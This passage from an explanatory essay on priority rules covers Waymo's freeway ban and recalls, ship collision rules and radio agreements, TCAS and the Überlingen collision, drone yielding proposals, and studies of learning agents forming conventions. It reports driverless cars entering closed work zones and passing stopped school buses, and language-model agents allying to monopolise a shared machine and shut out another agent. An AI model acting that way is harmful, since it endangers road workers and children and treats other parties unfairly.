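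### Closed lanes and the freeway ban

Five days later, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Its main reason was "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) likewise points to three cars that entered a closed section of Route 101. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, instead attributes the ban to the traffic break, which the DMV also cited.

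| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Waymo pauses freeway rides because of trouble with construction zones |
| June | It files a recall describing more than a dozen incursions, and later resumes the rides |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| 5 November | Three cars enter the closure on Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass the traffic break on Interstate 280 |
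| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents |
| 11 November | The California ban takes effect |
| 17 November | The ban becomes public, and Waymo has also paused freeway rides in other states |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, one for closed lanes and one for hand-directed junctions |

Cones and barriers override lane markings much as an officer overrides a traffic light. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed for the June recall, gives two possible reasons why the company's cars drove into construction zones. The cars may have failed to recognise the zone, or they may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Better sensors would help a car that misses the cones, but not one that detects them and gives more weight to avoiding another hazard.

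Press reports differ on how many cars the November recalls cover. Rivers, citing the recall documents, gives 4,488, apparently the entire fleet, with both fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that figure probably comes from the June recall, which covered only the fifth generation. *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter from the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives exactly that number for June.

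In late November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix for the closed-lane fault and was keeping its driverless cars off freeways in the meantime. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban.

The closed-lane incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Waymo says that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But crash statistics don't count cars that block junctions, and a rare intrusion that ends without harm barely affects them. Road workers behind a row of cones rely on drivers to stay out, and may have no time to react if one doesn't.

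### How assertive should a driverless car be?

Driverless cars had trouble claiming their turn long before the blackout. In 2015 the New York Times reported that a car from Google's project, which later became Waymo, could not get through a four-way stop in a 2009 test. The car was waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, but they kept inching forward to gain an advantage.

A car that never creeps forward doesn't show that it intends to go next, and drivers who notice this can go first at little risk. If nine drivers in ten do so, an average of nine will go ahead before one gives way. By 2011, IEEE Spectrum reported at the time, Google's engineers had programmed their car to edge forward a little to show its intention if other drivers did not let it take its turn.

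Tesla copied a different human habit, the rolling stop. In early 2022 it recalled nearly 54,000 cars because a test version of its driver-assistance software could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles (9 km) an hour. The software did this only when it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, so the feature saved time but did not help a car make others yield. The regulator objected that it raised the risk of a crash, and Tesla removed it with an update. A full stop gives the car more time to detect someone it has missed, who may be relying on the car to stop.

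Video studies show that edging forward is not enough by itself. In *The Halting Problem* (2023), Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed uploaded videos of Waymo and Tesla cars in traffic. The cars sometimes failed to yield, and sometimes failed to go when another driver had yielded to them. The second mistake can leave both waiting. People tend to upload striking moments, so the videos can show how these encounters go wrong but not how often. The cars have also changed a good deal since then.

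Waymo has been making its cars drive more assertively. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that the change was noticeable, and a manager at the company said busy San Francisco traffic had made it necessary. After the blackout, Waymo also promised updates that would let its cars cross junctions where the signals are out "more decisively".

Moving too soon is dangerous around school buses. American drivers must generally stay stopped while a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or were stopping, for a bus and then drove on before these signals ended. According to the filing, Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. If that feature contributed to the fault, the cars were clearing the way for a bus when they should have stayed stopped.

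Most of the violations that regulators are now examining happened after Waymo updated the software, according to Claims Journal. In November 2026 the federal regulator opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 cars to find out whether the remedy had failed. Making the cars less cautious everywhere would get them through junctions faster when the signals are out, but it could also make them more likely to set off while a school bus or a police officer is still signalling them to stop.

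## How do ships and aircraft combine right-of-way rules with messages?

Seafarers have long had to judge when to stop relying on a rule that another vessel may be ignoring. The current International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) date from 1972. Under these rules, when two power-driven ships are on crossing courses, the one with the other on its starboard (right) side must give way. An overtaking ship gives way to the ship ahead, and two ships meeting head-on both turn to starboard.

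The ship that does not have to give way, called the stand-on vessel, must keep its course and speed because the other crew is planning a manoeuvre around its present track. If both ships change course, they could still collide, as Practical Boat Owner's *Stand-on vessel* explains. The magazine adds that the rules give no vessel a right of way, since even the stand-on vessel must act if nothing else will prevent a collision.

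These roles apply only while the ships are in sight of one another. In fog there is no stand-on vessel, and both ships must take early action to avoid a collision.

### When to stop relying on the other ship

*Rule 17* takes the stand-on vessel through three stages:

1. It must keep its course and speed.
2. It may manoeuvre as soon as it becomes apparent that the other ship is not taking appropriate action.
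3. It must manoeuvre once the ships are so close that the other ship can no longer prevent a collision alone.

The second stage gave officers more freedom. The U.S. Coast Guard (1973) told mariners that the new rules would let a stand-on vessel act somewhat earlier. The other vessel must still give way throughout, and FindLaw's *Action by stand-on vessel (Rule 17)* shows the same provision in the law for US inland waters.

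The rule does not define "becomes apparent" numerically, but an example shows how doubt can build up. Suppose an officer on the stand-on vessel is initially 95% sure that the other ship will give way, and that half of the ships that give way have turned by 6 nautical miles away and 90% by 3 miles. If the other ship has not turned at 6 miles, the officer should still be 90% sure that it will. If it has not turned at 3 miles, the officer should be only 66% sure, well below the 85% that the crossing game requires. Two ships crossing at right angles at 15 knots each would then have about eight and a half minutes left before collision.

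The officer can hold course a little longer and still turn away, so the ship's safety doesn't depend entirely on that estimate, the way a driver's does when pulling out at a crossing. But in the second stage, the other crew can no longer be sure that the stand-on vessel will hold its course. If they turn late, just as the stand-on vessel turns, the two manoeuvres could cancel out.

Rule 17 reduces this danger by limiting which way the stand-on vessel may turn. In a crossing, the stand-on vessel should, if circumstances allow, avoid turning to port (left) for a ship on its port side. That ship would normally give way by turning to starboard (right) and passing behind, so a turn to port would take the stand-on vessel towards the other ship's new path.

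### Five short blasts

The rules also require a ship's crew to sound at least five short, rapid blasts on the whistle if they cannot understand what the crew of another ship in sight intends, or doubt that the other crew is doing enough to avoid a collision. They may also flash a light in the same pattern.

This signal contains no proposal, so the other crew cannot agree to the wrong manoeuvre. It also requires no shared language or ship's name. Its main weakness is its short range. The rules give a range of about 2 miles for the whistle of a ship 200 metres long, which in the example above leaves less than six minutes.

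Other whistle signals announce a manoeuvre as the ship makes it, so the other crew can soon check the signal against what the ship does. One short blast means "I am altering my course to starboard", two mean the same to port, and three mean that the engines are running astern.

### Agreements by radio

Officers can use VHF radio to agree on how to avoid each other while their ships are still far apart. The UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency advises against this in *MGN 324 (M+F) Amendment 2* (2022), which describes many collisions where investigators found that one or both crews had been using the radio to try to avoid the other ship.

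When an officer radios another ship at night, in poor visibility or with several ships nearby, the officer can rarely be certain which ship has answered. Even if the right one answers, the two officers may misunderstand each other, and making contact takes time they could have used to follow the rules. They may also agree to do something that the rules forbid. In a 1995 collision case, the judge said that talking on the radio had probably distracted the officers from their radar.

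In a case published in 2002, two ships were approaching each other in fog when someone on one of them called for a "red to red" passing. This means port side to port side, because ships carry a red light on their port side. The other crew acknowledged the call, but the caller had a poor command of English and had meant "green to green", or starboard to starboard. Neither crew properly checked what the other was doing, and the ships collided.

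In another case, published in 2006, an officer agreed on a starboard-to-starboard passing with someone on the wrong ship, a third vessel that nobody ever identified. The agreement required one vessel to turn against the rules. By the time the two crews realised they had turned towards each other, they were too close to avoid a collision. According to *MGN 324*, the ships would have passed clear despite the mistaken identity if the agreed turn had complied with the rules.

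Suppose two crews in the crossing game agree to reverse the usual priority, but 5% of such calls reach the wrong ship. In those cases, the intended ship follows the rule and goes, and so does the caller. The pair's average total payoff falls from 3 to 1.85. A call that only confirms the rule does no such harm if it reaches the wrong ship, because the ship that missed it will follow the rule anyway.

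Better identification would not remove every problem. In a collision that the notice dates to 2014, the officers of a bulk carrier and a container ship relied entirely on the radio to negotiate a manoeuvre contrary to the rules, in open sea with very little traffic. They negotiated in a language other than English, the working language of both ships, so an officer who took over during the encounter could not understand what they had arranged.

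### What radio is good for

The collision cases cannot show how dangerous radio agreements are on average, because nobody investigates the agreements that end well, which may be common. *Misuse of VHF radio communications and the COLREGS*, from the confidential reporting programme CHIRP, quotes a watchkeeper who complained of "continuous chatter" between ships making agreements, and of a huge increase over ten years. If this one person's impression is right, most of these conversations presumably do not end in a collision.

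An officer on a large ship can announce a turn by radio before other ships can see the slow turn begin. The rules mostly deal with ships in pairs, so a vessel between two others may have to hold its course for one while giving way to the other. Officers could resolve this conflict by radio, but this is also when they are most likely to confuse one ship with another.

Most commercial ships now broadcast their name, position and course through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which makes it easier to radio the right ship. The UK agency still considers it dangerous to discuss manoeuvres by radio, partly because AIS data can be wrong and small craft may not carry the equipment. It accepts that crews sometimes do so, for example in waters where a local pilot guides the ship, but asks them to follow the rules as far as possible. *MGN 715 (M+F)*, another British notice, still advises crews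 to answer radio calls promptly and signal their manoeuvres early.

The rule on American inland waters is more favourable to agreement by radio. One ship proposes a manoeuvre by whistle and the other repeats the signal to agree, but the crews may agree by radio instead. If they fail to agree by radio, they must exchange whistle signals, which prevail over the radio if the two conflict. Agreeing by radio probably works better on a river, where many of the pilots share a language and know the local traffic, than between strangers in fog.

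### Ships without a crew

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency responsible for the COLREGs, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* for cargo ships that can operate by themselves or by remote control. Under the code, these ships are expected to comply with the COLREGs and have no new priority rule of their own, so other crews can rely on the same rules whether or not anyone is aboard.

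The navigation system should continuously monitor everything it needs for safe navigation, predict how the situation will develop, and act in good time. People must be able to override it immediately. One master is responsible for the ship at any one time, but may work from a control centre ashore if nobody is on board.

The code is voluntary, and most of its provisions are worded with "should". It took effect on 1 July 2026 for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026). The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version in 2030 that would enter into force in 2032.

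The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) reports that most autonomous navigation systems cannot interpret sound signals or radio calls, and that the code's February draft set no specific standard for doing so. The navigation chapter that the IMO adopted doesn't set one either. The COLREGs require a lookout by hearing as well as sight, so a ship that cannot recognise five short blasts would struggle to comply with them, however well it manoeuvres.

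A lost connection could cause a different conflict. The code calls for measures to handle such a loss, including a switch to a predefined "fallback state" when necessary. But a ship that stops whenever it loses contact with the shore would break Rule 17 if it were the stand-on vessel, which the other crew expects to keep its speed. The safest fallback at sea therefore depends on whether the ship is the stand-on vessel at the time. Waymo's cars raised a similar problem when they waited at dark traffic lights for an answer.

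### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

Aircraft have a priority rule much like the one for ships. When two converge at about the same height, the one that has the other on its right gives way. But pilots of fast jets may see each other too late to apply this rule, so air traffic controllers keep airliners apart. If the controllers fail, the last defence is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a computer on board each aircraft.

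TCAS sends radio queries, which the transponders of nearby aircraft answer automatically. It uses the time each reply takes to calculate that aircraft's distance, and the reply also contains the aircraft's altitude. It estimates how many seconds remain until the closest approach. At normal cruising heights, the pilots hear "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before that point. At about 35 seconds, they receive an order, called a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend".

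The two aircraft must not both climb or both descend. They agree on opposite directions in a few steps:

1. The first computer to identify a threat calculates how much separation it would gain by going up or down. It prefers a direction that does not take it through the other aircraft's altitude.
2. If it chooses to climb, it sends the other computer a message that rules out climbing, and it repeats this message every second.
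3. The second computer receives the message before making its own choice, and so chooses to descend.
4. If both choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, the aircraft with the higher identity number reverses its choice.

The number is the permanent address of the aircraft's transponder. It only breaks ties, as in Lamport's bakery algorithm. The fixed order isn't unfair here, because neither pilot has a reason to prefer climbing to descending.

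The second computer is designed to accept the first one's choice, so the message is binding rather than cheap talk. The system assumes that the pilots will respond within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. In the remaining half-minute, each aircraft would move about 700 feet up or down. But the computers cannot fly the manoeuvre themselves, so their agreement is useless if either crew does something else.

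### The Überlingen collision

That happened on the night of 1 July 2002 above Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. A Tupolev passenger jet was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo jet was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels, both at 36,000 feet. A controller in Zurich was responsible for them. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

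| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts down. TCAS orders its crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and begins to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the order to climb. The pilot in command replies that the controller "is guiding us down" |
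| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board die |

The Boeing would normally have had to give way because the Tupolev was on its right. But in the dark, neither crew could judge the other's path by eye until it was too late. BFU concluded that the right-of-way rules had "no practical significance" in this case.

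The controller's instruction came too late to maintain the required separation, but it was not dangerous by itself. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The four combinations show where the danger lay:

| | Boeing descends, as TCAS ordered | Boeing stays level, as the controller expected |
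|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev climbs, as TCAS ordered** | They pass | They pass |
| **Tupolev descends, as the controller ordered** | They collide | They pass |

The controller did not know that the Boeing was descending. He was working alone at two desks with separate radio frequencies while a colleague rested, a practice that the company's managers had tolerated for years. He was also busy with a delayed Airbus. Maintenance had disabled a visual collision warning and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to call him eleven times, but the calls did not get through. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus.

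The controller, who seemed to understand the situation, had ordered the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they had already begun to do so when TCAS issued an instruction to climb. He then repeated his order and mentioned traffic on their right, although the Boeing was on their left. The climb instruction also implied that the Boeing's crew had probably received one to descend, but the BFU found that the Tupolev's crew had not taken this into account.

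### Which order comes first?

The Tupolev crew's instructions were unclear. Their operations manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order, yet its description of TCAS gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. International documents did not state clearly what to do when TCAS and air traffic control conflicted. Albright (2012) writes in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that American rules already put TCAS first. He also describes a near-collision over Japan in January 2001, involving two aircraft with 677 people on board, in which a trainee controller had likewise contradicted TCAS.

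Three months after Überlingen, BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow a TCAS advisory, even if a controller contradicts it before, during or after it is issued, unless following the advisory would be too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules accordingly in November 2003, as MiGFlug's *Überlingen* recounts.

This order of priority makes sense because TCAS acts only when normal separation has already failed, and because it coordinates both aircraft within seconds. The controller's radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until 8 seconds before the collision. A controller can also speak to only one crew at a time on a frequency. Having every crew follow the controller could also have worked, but the controller would then have had to notice each conflict in time.

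Controllers need to know when a crew is following a TCAS advisory. In the United States, once the crew reports this, the controller must not give it contrary instructions, and is not responsible for keeping the aircraft apart from others until the manoeuvre is over. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to make this report, and the controller did not hear it. BFU therefore also recommended a system that would send advisories to controllers automatically.

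Engineers have since made TCAS less dependent on both crews obeying it. A later version of the software detects when two aircraft at similar heights are both climbing or both descending because one pilot has not followed the advisory. It can then reverse the other pilot's advisory.

### Drones and silent aircraft

Small drones in the United States must normally yield to every other aircraft. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed different rules, known as Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. These drones would have to yield to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position by radio, and to all aircraft near airports and in some other busy places. Elsewhere at low altitude, they would have priority over aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Any final rule may differ.

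The broadcast would therefore determine who goes first, even though it carries no message about priority. A drone can pick up a radio signal with light, cheap equipment, but it needs cameras or radar to detect an aircraft that isn't broadcasting. The proposal would also give pilots a reason to buy a transmitter.

But a pilot without a transmitter would have to give way to a drone that is very hard to see. A transmitter that fails unnoticed could be worse. The pilot would expect the drone to yield, but the drone's software would treat the silence as permission to continue, so neither would give way. Casimiro and colleagues' negotiation scheme for cars avoids this danger by never treating silence as permission.

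Keeping the old priority would not by itself prevent such a collision, because a drone cannot yield to an aircraft it has not detected. The drone would also need sensors that can detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, and the proposal would spare many operators that expense.

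## Do artificial agents form priority rules of their own, and does talking help them?

Engineers and regulators wrote the rules that driverless cars, ships and drones follow, but software agents can also develop rules by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually comes to favour the actions that have brought the highest rewards.

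Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, trained simulated cars by rewarding them for reaching their destinations quickly without colliding, but gave them no traffic rules. The cars still learned to obey traffic signals and keep to lanes. Crowded roads and imperfect perception were both crucial to this result, presumably because a car that sees every other car clearly can simply react to each one.

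Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, simulated a single junction on a grid, where each car sees only three nearby cells. When two cars are about to enter the same cell, each chooses to go or stop and remembers how well that worked. If both go, each loses 6. A car that goes while the other stops gets 5. The payoff for stopping starts at 0 and falls towards −6 the longer the car waits.

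With equal traffic on both roads, the cars learned a firm rule in all 1,000 runs, but chance determined which one. In 508 runs, the north–south cars learned to go and the east–west cars learned to stop. In the other 492, they learned the reverse, which is close to the split coin tosses would give.

When the north–south road carried 30% more traffic, the east–west cars learned to stop, which kept the average delay down. Learning this took about 25,000 time steps. When the researchers then moved the extra traffic to the east–west road, the rule reversed within about 6,000 steps.

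Each new car started with what earlier cars travelling in the same direction had learned, so these cars did not each work out the rule alone. They also had less reason to be careful than real drivers. While stopping carries no penalty, a car should go if the chance that the other will stop is at least 55%. After three steps of waiting, a 24% chance is enough, and after six steps stopping is as bad as a crash. The cars learned largely by crashing, and collisions became rare only after about 20,000 steps.

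In another version, cars with priority gave way to cars that had been delayed much more. The number of cars delayed by six steps, the longest delay, fell from 650 to 425. But this exception required a car to know the other's total delay, which the priority rule alone did not.

### Why learned rules fail with strangers

Cars are sure to end up with the same rule only if they learn together. Suppose two companies train their cars by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself, and each fleet is equally likely to learn "give way to the right" or "give way to the left". Cars from the same fleet then average 1.5 in the crossing game. If the fleets have learned different rules, two cars from different fleets always both go or both wait, and average −5. Before training, each company can therefore expect an average of −1.75 when its cars meet the other company's, far worse than the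 0.15 for cars with no rule.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports the same problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give each other a limited number of hints about colours and numbers. Agents trained by self-play scored almost 24 out of 25 with their training partners but only 2.5 with partners trained separately by the same method. For example, one agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it to mean "play your second card".

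Their remedy, other-play, prevents agents from relying on arbitrary choices. The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so the training program shuffles them differently for each player. A private code such as "blue means discard" then stops working, and the agents have to find a strategy that doesn't need one.

A simpler game shows why this can mean giving up some reward. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers, and they get a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play agents learn to choose one of the nine better levers, but strangers who do this match only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. Other-play agents choose the lever that gives 0.9, because it is the only one that stands out.

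The table shows average Hanabi scores. The "extra task" trained agents to predict which of their cards they could play.

| Training | With training partner | With separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play also seemed to help with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. In 20 comparisons that used the same deck for both agents, the other-play agent scored higher in 15 and tied in two.

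At a crossing whose left and right sides are mirror images, cars trained with other-play would adopt neither "give way to the right" nor "give way to the left", since a stranger could have learned either. They might go in order of arrival, because making the first car wait for the second usually wastes time. But they could never learn from other-play which side the local drivers yield to.

To learn the convention that local drivers follow, a car has to observe them. Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich developed a method that uses a small amount of observed behaviour to steer self-play towards a group's existing convention. A car trained this way could learn a country's priority rule before driving there, if the recordings of traffic include enough encounters that distinguish that rule from others.

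In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) trained agents with some partners that always followed one convention and others that could adapt to several but not all. The agents learned to test whether a partner would switch to a better convention before adopting the partner's own. When some conventions gave higher rewards than others, the paper reports gains of 10–50% over earlier methods with adaptable partners, and losses of up to 5% with inflexible ones.

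The biggest gains came in a simulated manufacturing task, where agents trained by other methods often got stuck. Each kept repeating noncommittal actions while it waited for the other to choose, as two overly polite drivers might. An agent willing to lead can break the deadlock, but testing a partner is much riskier on the road than in a factory simulation. A driver who tests another by going out of turn loses 11 if the other does not give way, so edging forward is a safer test.

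### Learning from sanctions

A newcomer can also learn a rule from other agents' objections. In 2022, Köster and colleagues simulated agents that had to learn to avoid a poisonous berry. The poison took effect only later, so the agents did better when others punished them for eating the berry. They did better still when others also punished them for eating a harmless berry. This "silly rule" gave the agents more practice at enforcing rules, which helped them with the useful one.

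*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can work out such rules. Because the models may already know common customs from their training text, the researchers invented 50 arbitrary rules, such as queueing in a zigzag. A newcomer spent 200 steps in a small simulated place, such as a café, among agents that mostly followed a hidden rule. A red X appeared on any agent that broke it. The newcomer then had to complete new tasks without breaking the rule.

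| Newcomer | All rules | Queueing rules | Rules for sharing seats or doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% | 67% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 21% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 91% | 92% | 85% |
| Best human on each rule | 88% | 88% | 67% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about twice as well when it knew the rule, so its main difficulty was discovering the rule rather than following it. The human figures overstate how well people do, because they cover only half of the rules and count only the best performance on each.

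The models learned mostly from their own punishments, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that it had to keep its distance from agents in other groups. It saw others break this imaginary rule 173 times without a penalty, but revised this belief only after receiving a penalty itself. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others at least as much as on their own penalties.

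Learning priority rules this way would be dangerous on the road, where the first penalty may be a crash. Real sanctions are also harder to learn from than those in Li and colleagues' simulation, where every violation immediately drew a visible mark. In Milgram's queues, by contrast, about half of the intrusions drew no objection.

### Language models that cannot talk to each other

Language models can sometimes coordinate without any experience of each other, by choosing what stands out. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Participants simply picked an answer in one version, guessed what a random partner would pick in another, and tried to match the partner in a third.

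The score is the chance that two randomly chosen participants give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. Random answers score about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5. The models scored higher than people when the instruction was just to pick, apparently because the models favoured features such as an option's place in the list. When people were trying to coordinate, they caught up, and they did clearly better than the models on the Nottingham questions.

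More reasoning did not help the models. One model often wrote long explanations and then chose the first option, even though the options were in random order. Prompting the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans brought them up to the human level or above.

However, these questions reward agents for making the same choice, whereas at a crossing one driver must wait while the other goes. Two copies of one model are more likely to choose alike, which helps them answer the questions but is dangerous at a crossing if both decide to go.

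Aharon and colleagues also used a game closer to the crossing. Two players sit at different places on a board with several disks, and each decides independently who should get each disk. If they agree, that player gets the disk's value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. The researchers matched the models' choices with recorded choices by students:

| Model | Average for the model | Average for the human |
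|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.5 | 18.8 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 28.5 | 32.0 |

The larger model earned no more for itself than the smaller one, but people did far better with it. It performed about as well as a program that gives each disk to the nearest player, a priority rule based on position. Prompting either model to be greedy lowered its own earnings. But mistakes do little harm in this game, so a player should claim a disk if the other is more than 14% likely to concede it, compared with 85% at the crossing.

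Conventions can also form over many encounters. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had language-model agents meet in pairs and try to choose the same name for something. Populations settled on one name without central direction. A population could strongly favour one name even when individual agents had shown no preference, so the choice was not always as arbitrary as it was for the simulated cars. A committed minority could also get the rest to switch.

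### Five agents and one machine

In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) let five language-model agents negotiate over a shared machine. Each agent has to rebuild a different computer program from a working copy and its documentation, and can run programs only on that machine, which serves one agent at a time. In the standard setup, each agent has 25 minutes per task and 1,000 credits to bid with. Waiting for the machine uses up an agent's time, but negotiating does not.

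A negotiation has up to four steps:

1. Each agent states which place in the order it wants, how long it needs, and how much it bids.
2. It explains why it deserves that place.
3. It can exchange private messages with other agents.
4. It votes on the order, the length of each turn and its own payment, and a scheduler combines the votes.

The agents were instructed to treat bids as the main criterion, and nearly all of their discussions involved price. But they also used other rules to support a bid, break a tie or justify giving way. The table gives the percentage of negotiation rounds in which this happened during each model's first task. A dash means none was reported.

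| Model | Shortest job first | Nearest deadline first | Order of arrival | Returning favours | Making or citing new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44 | 3 | 6 | 19 | 19 |
| Kimi K3 | 32 | 30 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 18 | 3 | 18 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 50 | 32 | 6 | 21 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 7 | 15 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14 | 2 | – | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29 | 19 | 27 | – | 2 |
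| gpt-oss-120b | 15 | 6 | – | 4 | – |

The agents did not invent the rules in the first three columns. Computer scientists have used them for decades, and the models probably know them from their training text. Kumar and colleagues use the term "institution" only for rules and commitments that agents devise themselves and that last beyond a single round. Most of these institutions appeared in the four newest large models, at the top of the table. Giving GPT-5.6 Luna more time to reason produced no favours, reputations or alliances.

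Shortest job first was the most common of the three rules in every model, and it shortens the average wait. If three agents need the machine for 30, 60 and 120 seconds, they wait 40 seconds on average when the shortest job goes first and 100 when the longest does. An agent also has little reason to understate how long it needs, since its turn would then be too short. Claims about deadlines are easier to fake, because an agent's remaining time is private. They are cheap talk, like the claims of urgency that every selfish driver would make.

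One agent also proposed a tie-break rule, that the lowest task number should go first, and called it "the only rule every reasoning block can replicate without coordination." Another later cited it as the established rule. Lamport's bakery algorithm breaks ties in much the same way. Here the agents chose the rule themselves, but they used messages to establish it, even though they could then apply it without messages.

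The percentages measure how often agents raised a rule, not how often it decided the order. Three language models did the classifying, including GPT-5.6 Luna, which is also one of the models in the table. Their categories may be loose. In the example given for order of arrival, an agent argues that arrival order had never been an accepted tie-breaker.

### Favours, memory and bidding wars

Some agents gave up a better place to keep an earlier promise. One explained that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment." In GLM-5.3, this kind of behaviour depended on memory. Agents with memory returned favours in 18% of rounds and formed alliances in 27%, while agents without it did neither. The comparison covers only social behaviour, so it doesn't show whether agents also need memory for simple rules like shortest job first.

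As a run went on, agents raised their bids and their alliances tended to break up. Having more money also still helped agents win. One GPT-5.6 Luna agent that started with 500 extra credits came first in 73% of the rounds it joined, whereas five equal agents would average 20% each. A richer GLM-5.3 agent won 45% of rounds while it had most of its money, but only 11% once it had spent most of it.

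Agents seemed to rely more on rules when they could change their bids during a negotiation. The share of exchanges in which they made or cited rules then rose from 33% in the first task to 73% in the third. When they could not change their bids, it fell from 48% to 37%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that agents who could keep revising their bids learned that renegotiating took effort and brought little benefit. A known rule lets them avoid repeating the same argument.

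Nobody knows yet whether the agents' rules helped them get more done. Kumar and colleagues did not compare the results with those of a central scheduler, and no agent finished its program in the first task. They also note that reports written after each task encouraged agents to drop any strategy that had not completed the task, which may have weakened the agents' arrangements. Groups of different models, or newcomers joining an established group, might behave differently.

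Agents can form alliances that leave another agent out. In an experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents A, B and C queued for one processor in that order. Each had a six-hour job followed by a four-hour job, and went to the back of the queue after each. Only the first 20 hours were cheap. An agent that had just finished a job could also move another agent to the front. In four of six trials, A used this power, always for C and never for B. C often did the same for A. When moving another agent cost nothing, A and C tended to use up all the cheap hours, and B could not afford to finish.

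Huang and colleagues treat this as a failure caused by agents monopolising the resource. It was bad for B, but strict first-come order would have been worse overall. The three long jobs would have taken 18 hours, leaving two cheap hours, too few for any short job. No agent could have afforded a short job at the higher price, so none would have finished both jobs, whereas the alliance let two agents finish. A also had a practical reason not to favour B, who was already next. A better rule would have let two agents finish without letting A choose which two.

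### Locks and messages in shared code

Agents that work on the same software can divide the work by a first-come rule. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic project in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. An agent claimed a task by adding a lock file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control system that stored the code forced the second to choose another.

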